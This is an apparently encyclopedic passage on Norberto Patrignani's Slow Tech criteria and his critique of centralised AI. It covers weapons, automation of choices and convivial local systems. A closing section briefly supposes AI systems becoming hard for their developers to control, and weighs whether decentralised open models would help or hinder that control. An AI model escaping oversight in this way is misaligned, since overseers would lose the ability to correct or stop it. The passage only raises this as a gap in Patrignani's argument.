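For "clean", they cite two awards that Loccioni won in 2010, one for innovation and one from the environmental association Legambiente. Their definition covers the whole life of a device, but they don't discuss the robot's materials, its power consumption or what hospitals do with it when it wears out. For "fair", they cite the company's strong sense of social responsibility. They define the term to include workers along the entire supply chain, but don't mention who made the robot's motors and circuit boards.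 They have therefore made a case for one of the three criteria as they define them.

The publisher's page for the 2018 book describes Patrignani as scientific adviser to the Loccioni Group and includes praise for the book from Loccioni's innovation director. It is unclear whether he already advised the company in 2013. It would be sensible for someone else to repeat the assessment.

The robot is still a useful example because nothing about it is slow, except perhaps the consultation. If another year of meetings had delayed it, some patients would have kept receiving hand-mixed drugs. The 2013 paper doesn't take this drawback into account.

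Fairphone, a social enterprise that dates from 2010, is the better-known example. The roadmap cites it as an early sign of fair trade in electronics, and *The clean side of Slow Tech* mentions it among new approaches to designing and building smartphones. It would probably raise the opposite problem to the robot, because a phone can come from a well-run factory and be easy to repair but still interrupt its owner as often as any other. A buyer who wanted all three qualities would have to ask about the software as well as the supply chain.

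### Reception

The most direct published response is Kathrin Otrel-Cass's commentary *Towards more responsibility in ICT* (2015), which appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society* as *The clean side of Slow Tech*. Otrel-Cass, then at Aalborg University in Denmark, mostly agrees with the article and calls the comparison with Slow Food timely. She adds that sustainability also has social and human aspects. Patrignani and Whitehouse could answer that these belong under "good" and "fair", which the article mentions only briefly.

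Her point about behaviour is more of a challenge. She suggests using the psychologist Paul Stern's framework, which traces behaviour to values, beliefs and norms, to examine whether consumers will go on accumulating goods. She also cites the economist Herman Daly, who thought "sustainable growth" impossible because sustainable behaviour requires people to use less. If Daly is right, cleaner devices won't be enough unless people also buy fewer of them. Patrignani and Whitehouse also want people to replace devices less often, but they have no theory of why someone with a working phone buys a new one.

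Stronger criticism is hard to find, and so is evidence of adoption. The book's endorsements come mainly from academics in related fields, including Kavathatzopoulos. A scientist at the chemical company Solvay also praised it, but that doesn't mean the company uses the criteria. No public record exists of a firm redesigning a product because of Slow Tech. The roadmap's best example of change in the industry is the independent inspections of factories run by Foxconn, which assembles electronics for other companies. The inspections followed press reports about working conditions there and took place before the first joint paper appeared.

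### Conflicting criteria and faster competitors

Recycling a city's old computers is cleaner than mining new metal, but *The clean side of Slow Tech* describes extracting materials from electronic waste as extremely dangerous work. It also notes that recycling costs ten times as much in the United States as in China. The cheaper way to recycle may therefore be unfair, and because the three criteria are not weighted, the city cannot use them to decide how much danger to accept for a given amount of recovered metal.

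The closest Patrignani and Whitehouse come to a reply is in the roadmap, where they say that they took the three values straight from Slow Food and don't claim these rank above all others. That leaves room for further values, such as affordability, but it doesn't help when two of the three conflict. Their description of Slow Tech as a compass is a better defence. They want designers to notice the dangerous work before signing the recycling contract, and the questions can help with that without weighting the values. The questions wouldn't be enough for certification, because an inspector would have to decide whether a very clean but slightly unfair product passes.

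A firm that slows down may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Patrignani and Whitehouse accept that clean ICT often costs more, and explain that today's devices are cheap because their price excludes much of the harm done in making them. They put some hope in consumers. In surveys by the market research company Nielsen, the share of people willing to pay extra for products from socially and environmentally committed companies rose from 45 per cent in 2011 to 55 per cent in 2014. But people often don't shop the way they say they will in surveys, and Nielsen itself asks in its report's subtitle whether concern converts to consumption.

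Regulation is the more convincing answer. In 2019 Patrignani and Whitehouse called for strict rules on new products that are not recyclable or repairable, or that lack an assessment of their whole life cycle. If every phone on sale has to meet the same standard, a careful manufacturer is no longer at a disadvantage for meeting it. A 2015 post on Rufus Pollock's website, which also starts from Slow Food, similarly argues that individual choices would help but that slowing technology down would need coordinated action. A diner can choose a slow meal alone, but if one phone maker skips a year's model, its rivals' new phones will still be on sale. *The clean side of Slow Tech* leaves open whether a market economy can produce clean ICT at all.

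## His position on artificial intelligence

Patrignani thinks that artificial intelligence is unsustainable in the hands of a few large technology firms, and that people should use the same methods in small, local systems they control. He made this case most fully in a lecture in Genoa on 15 December 2025. In the lecture's announcement, he calls centralised AI socially, ethically and environmentally unsustainable, a technology of domination and the main instrument of war in this century. He also asks whether a "convivial" AI could exist.

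The record of the lecture is a set of 54 slides, and another 35 remain from an earlier talk in Milan in November 2019. The slides only outline his argument, and many contain just a picture, a source and a quotation from somebody else, so a reader has to guess how he connected them. No text or talk of his from 2026 is on public record. Agenda Digitale (2026), an Italian publication on digital policy, lists him among the academics at the front of its May–August volume, but his views can't be inferred from that listing.

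### The case against centralised AI

Patrignani begins the social part of his case with the people who label data. ImageNet, presented in 2009, is a collection of 14 million pictures in more than 20,000 categories. He notes that 49,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled the pictures by hand at about 50 a minute. He heads a later slide on such labour "humans as a service", and in the next he asks whether it is now the turn of white-collar workers.

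He relies on two researchers for the ethical part of his position. Fei-Fei Li, who led ImageNet, wrote that the new systems' lack of transparency made it harder to tell what they could do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, worried that people would no longer be able to know what is true.

Patrignani also shows how large the firms have become. Nine days before the lecture, Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon were each worth more on the stock market than Italy's annual output of $2.3 trillion. The concentration is real, but the comparison exaggerates it because a company's market value reflects what investors expect it to earn over many years.

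Patrignani describes companion chatbots and autonomous weapons as a "desperate" turn towards making money from existing AI. He also quotes Peter Thiel, co-founder of the data-analysis firm Palantir, who called AI a military technology "at its core". Thiel had a commercial reason to think so, since Palantir sells to armed forces. Other Italian academics share Patrignani's concern. In *Imperialismo Digitale*, the slides for a talk at the Nexa Center, Guarascio (2026) describes a merger of Big Tech with the military and a conflict between two "military-digital complexes", one American and one Chinese. *Ricerca e democrazia nell'epoca delle Big Tech* (2026), a dossier by the Italian research group Gruppo 2003, connects the firms' economic and scientific power with surveillance and the loss of researchers.

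None of this establishes that AI is the main instrument of war, because Patrignani does not estimate how much of the fighting depends on it. It would be easier to defend the claim that AI is increasingly important in war and that a few firms supply much of it.

Patrignani's environmental evidence is mostly about electricity. He puts the consumption of the world's data centres at 333 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2022, 536 in 2025 and 1,065 in 2030. For scale, he sets the 2025 figure beside 312 TWh for Italy, almost certainly the whole country's consumption. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated about 415 TWh for 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 for 2030. His numbers are therefore a little high but roughly right. They cover all data centres, including those that store email and stream films, so AI accounts for only part of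 the total.

Patrignani had been less careful in Milan, where he reproduced a forecast that by 2025, with 150 billion sensors online, the world's data would double every 12 hours. At that rate, the total would grow about a millionfold in ten days.

### Machines calibrated with data

Patrignani usually puts "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks, and in Genoa he preferred "machines calibrated with (lots of) data". Calibrating an instrument means adjusting it until its readings match known values. A thermometer maker, for example, marks the levels the liquid reaches in melting ice and boiling water as 0 and 100, and the thermometer can then measure temperatures in between.

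Machine learning does something similar with far more adjustable parts. In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules and the computer applies them. In machine learning, developers supply examples for which they already know the right answer. The program produces an answer, compares it with the right one, and changes its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Patrignani traces this loop to cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of feedback and control. He calls the training stage "calibration" and the later use of the system on new data "calculation".

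The phrase avoids any suggestion of a mind and reminds listeners that somebody chose the data. He was already talking about calibrating algorithms in 2019, so the phrase is not a reaction to chatbots. He talked about it again in the notice for his 2024 seminar.

But knowing how a machine was made doesn't tell anyone what it can do. Beppe (2026) refused to sign an open letter about AI for roughly this reason in *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, a May message to the Nexa Center's mailing list. He agreed that these systems work differently from the brain, but thought that what matters is whether they can do the tasks people give them.

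Patrignani asks whether chatbots are "empirical artefacts" like early steam engines, which people ran without understanding why they worked. He dates James Watt's engine to 1788 and Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines to 1824, a gap of 36 years. The real gap was longer, because Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines in 1712. Carnot showed that an engine's operating temperatures limit how much work it can get from heat. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a chatbot of a given size can and can't do. But the comparison also lends considerable support to the opposing view, since steam engines changed the world long before Carnot explained them.

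### Deciding and choosing

Patrignani follows Joseph Weizenbaum on what people should leave to machines. Weizenbaum, who wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, is one of the thinkers he calls pneumatophores. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation, so people can eventually program it, while choosing is the product of judgement. Weizenbaum thought that the capacity to choose is what makes us human.

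If a hospital network has one kidney and two hundred patients on the waiting list, checking blood groups and ranking the patients by a formula is deciding. But somebody first has to choose how far the formula should favour a patient who has waited eight years over one who would live longer with the kidney. Calculation can't make that choice, because the answer is one of its inputs.

The example also exposes a weakness in the distinction. Once the doctors have chosen, they can write their choice into the formula as a number, and the computer can apply it to every kidney that arrives. The distinction therefore doesn't exclude automation, even where lives are at stake. It does support a demand that identifiable people make the choice and be able to change it when a patient's case is one they hadn't foreseen.

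In Milan, Patrignani illustrated the theme with Torino's metro, which has run without drivers since 2006, and MCAS, software on Boeing's 737 Max that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people. His slides include no commentary, but the examples work well together because both systems make automated decisions, while engineers and managers made the important choices, including Boeing's choice to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

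In Genoa he used the example of self-driving cars with an imaginary "ethics knob" that switches between moral theories. He took a problem for consequentialism, the theory that judges actions by their outcomes, from a 2022 lecture by the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini. A car that must hit one of two cyclists would do less harm by hitting the one with a helmet. But if all cars did this, wearing a helmet would become a risk, and fewer cyclists would wear one. A consequentialist can reply that the car's designers should count the effects of the rule as well as those of the single crash. The designers would then have to choose which effects to count and how far ahead to look, so they would need to use their judgement even with the knob.

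### From forecasting to prescribing

Patrignani fears that people are gradually giving up such choices. In their 2022 paper, Patrignani and Kavathatzopoulos describe a shift in how people use technology, from forecasting to predicting to prescribing. They define each term by the roots of the word. To forecast is to picture something in advance and estimate how it will be. To predict is to announce that it will happen, like a prophet. To prescribe is to write an instruction in advance, as a doctor does.

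For example, a one-in-five chance that a river will flood on Thursday is a forecast. An official who announces that the river will flood drops the uncertainty and makes a prediction. Software that closes the bridge as soon as the risk passes a threshold is prescribing. Closing the bridge may be right, but by then nobody is considering how ambulances will get across.

The Latin doesn't prove anything, and statisticians attach probabilities to what they call predictions. The argument depends only on the loss of the uncertainty and then of a person's chance to object.

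In the Milan talk, Patrignani discussed both this shift and the confusion of correlation with cause. He told the story of John Snow, the London doctor who in 1854 compared a map of cholera cases in Soho with the positions of the water pumps. Patrignani said a correlation like Snow's suggests a hypothesis, which researchers then have to test. A system that goes straight from a correlation to an instruction skips the test. He concluded that AI should support human choices, not replace them.

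### Autonomous weapons

Patrignani and Kavathatzopoulos describe lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without an operator approving each target, as a "terrible example" of the shift. They believe the choice to kill cannot be reduced to a programmed decision, and cite the Red Cross's view that armies should not cross this threshold.

CPSR's case against missile defence was mostly technical, whereas Patrignani's objection would apply even to a drone that never mistook a civilian for a soldier. His distinction commits him to forbidding such a drone even if it killed fewer civilians than frightened young soldiers do, and he doesn't discuss the civilians who would die because of the ban.

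A commander might also claim to have made the choice already, by deciding whom the weapon may attack, where and for how long. This is the same argument as the one for the kidney formula. The reply is that a battlefield changes faster than a transplant waiting list. A soldier may be surrendering by the time the drone arrives, and the commander chose before knowing that.

The 2022 paper says that machines are already killing in this way and cites a United Nations report on Libya. The report lists Kargu-2 drones, which also appear on a Genoa slide, among the weapons that hunted retreating fighters in 2020. It does not document a drone killing anyone without a human order, so the paper's wording is too strong.

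A ban on fully autonomous weapons would leave the problem of software that advises commanders. Tamburrini (2024) covers both kinds of system in *L'IA nell'azione bellica* and finds current efforts to regulate either inadequate. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve each target on a list formally makes the choice, but in practice the software has prescribed it. Patrignani's three stages describe this case better than they describe the drone.

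His wording has also become more careful. In 2019 he said that computer scientists must take responsibility for saying what can and cannot be automated. By 2024 he had changed this to what cannot "and must not" be automated. The addition matters because engineers keep finding ways to automate things that previously could not be automated.

### Convivial technology

Patrignani's alternative is convivial technology, which is open, community-based, decentralised and interoperable. The adjective comes from Ivan Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), though the Genoa slides don't mention Illich or define the four properties. Open means that anyone can inspect and reuse the design, and community-based means that users have a say in running it. Email is decentralised because many organisations run mail servers and no single firm owns the system, and it is interoperable because someone with a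 Gmail address can write to someone with a Proton address.

Most of his examples are substitutes for familiar services, such as OpenStreetMap for Google Maps, Jitsi for Zoom and Mastodon for the large social networks. Signal, one of his alternatives to WhatsApp, fits less well because, although it publishes its code, it runs on its own central servers and doesn't exchange messages with other services.

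Patrignani's AI examples include Kaituhi, a tool developed by a group of Māori women in New Zealand that automatically transcribes Māori speech and keeps the data within the community. He also cites an article in *Nature* on running open models on a laptop. As an example of low-power computing on site, he cites a study that used AI to diagnose faults in the windings of electric motors.

| Example | Open | Community-based | Decentralised | Interoperable |
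| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Māori transcription | Partly. Big Tech firms cannot have the data. | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Open model on a laptop | Yes, to the extent that its developers publish it | Often not. A large firm may have trained it. | In use, but rarely in training | Usually |
| Motor diagnosis | Depends on the maker | No. The factory owner runs it. | Yes | Depends on the maker |

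The Māori project is the most convincing case, and it succeeds partly because it is less open. If the community published its recordings for anyone to use, the large firms could train on them too. Patrignani doesn't say which property should take priority when two conflict.

He also wants to combine learning from data with explicit rules, and gives the example of diagnosing a car engine. A calibrated system picks out patterns in video of the engine's vibrations and in the frequency of its noise, and a status report shows a misfire. The program then searches a model of the engine's parts for one component that would explain both patterns and the misfire, and finds a faulty injector in cylinder 3. A mechanic can check this reasoning, and a small computer in the workshop may be enough to run the program.

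Such projects depend on other people's decisions. Patrignani lists Arduino, the Italian maker of open circuit boards, among his convivial technologies, and on another slide he cites the news that the American chip company Qualcomm was buying it. The designs remain open, but a large firm now has a say in what Arduino does next. Training a language model is even harder for a community to do alone. His list includes Apertus, an open model from Swiss public universities, which suggests that public money could fund training that is beyond the means of a village or a small business.

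He doesn't want people to avoid the commercial systems altogether. In one exercise for schools, pupils write a story based on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, get a chatbot to write another, and compare the two. Finally, they consider whether they could improve the human story.

### What AI can do

Two claims in the lecture are about what AI can do rather than who owns it. Patrignani quotes David Gross, who won the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, as saying that AI does not observe, verify or replicate, and only calculates the most probable answer. This was already out of date for mathematics. In 2024 AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker verifies proofs more strictly than most human referees do, rejecting any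 proof with a step that doesn't follow.

Gross is still partly right. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and a proof checker makes no observations, which matter more in physics than in mathematics. But the "insurmountable limit" in the quotation does not hold for verification. In February, Nardelli (2026) wrote in *Quattro motivi per ridimensionare le aspettative sull'Intelligenza Artificiale generativa* that major improvements would require combining these models with symbolic systems, and that it was far from clear when this would happen. AlphaProof had already combined the two in mathematics, since Lean is a symbolic system. Patrignani's own engine example also combines them, so he had less reason than Gross to think the limit permanent.

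His slide on business is titled "no results to be seen" and cites MIT NANDA's *State of AI in Business 2025*, alongside a newspaper headline that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI projects produce no value. But financial return is a narrow measure. Even Nardelli, who wants people to lower their expectations of generative AI, calls it extremely useful for routine tasks in fields the user has already mastered. His example is AI systems that assessed the rigour of papers in theoretical computer science. According to 81 per cent of the authors, the assessments helped make the papers clearer and more readable.

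That is the authors' own opinion, and a clearer paper is not necessarily more rigorous. Their opinion is also compatible with the headline, because people can find a tool helpful at work even if their employer's AI project earns nothing.

Patrignani could accept all of this and keep his main argument, because a system's abilities don't determine who controls it. Google decides who may use AlphaProof, even though anyone with a computer can check a proof in Lean. A more capable system also gives its owner more power, which strengthens the case for asking who owns it. But better results weaken his claim that centralised AI is unsustainable, since people will tolerate more electricity use and more concentrated control for a cure than for a companion chatbot. His alternative would also mean giving up more if small local models can't do the same work.

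### Loss of control

These concerns are about the wrong people controlling AI. The Genoa and Milan slides, the 2022 paper and the 2024 seminar notice do not discuss whether an AI system could escape its developers' control. He comes closest when he notes that Hinton left Google over the risks of AI, but the worry of Hinton's that he quotes is about truth.

The omission fits his vocabulary, since nobody expects a calibrated instrument to pursue aims of its own, but it leaves a gap in the proposal. If such systems became hard to control, decentralisation might help by preventing a single failure from spreading everywhere. It might also make control harder. The Māori community can switch off a transcription system that it runs itself, but nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it to their laptops.
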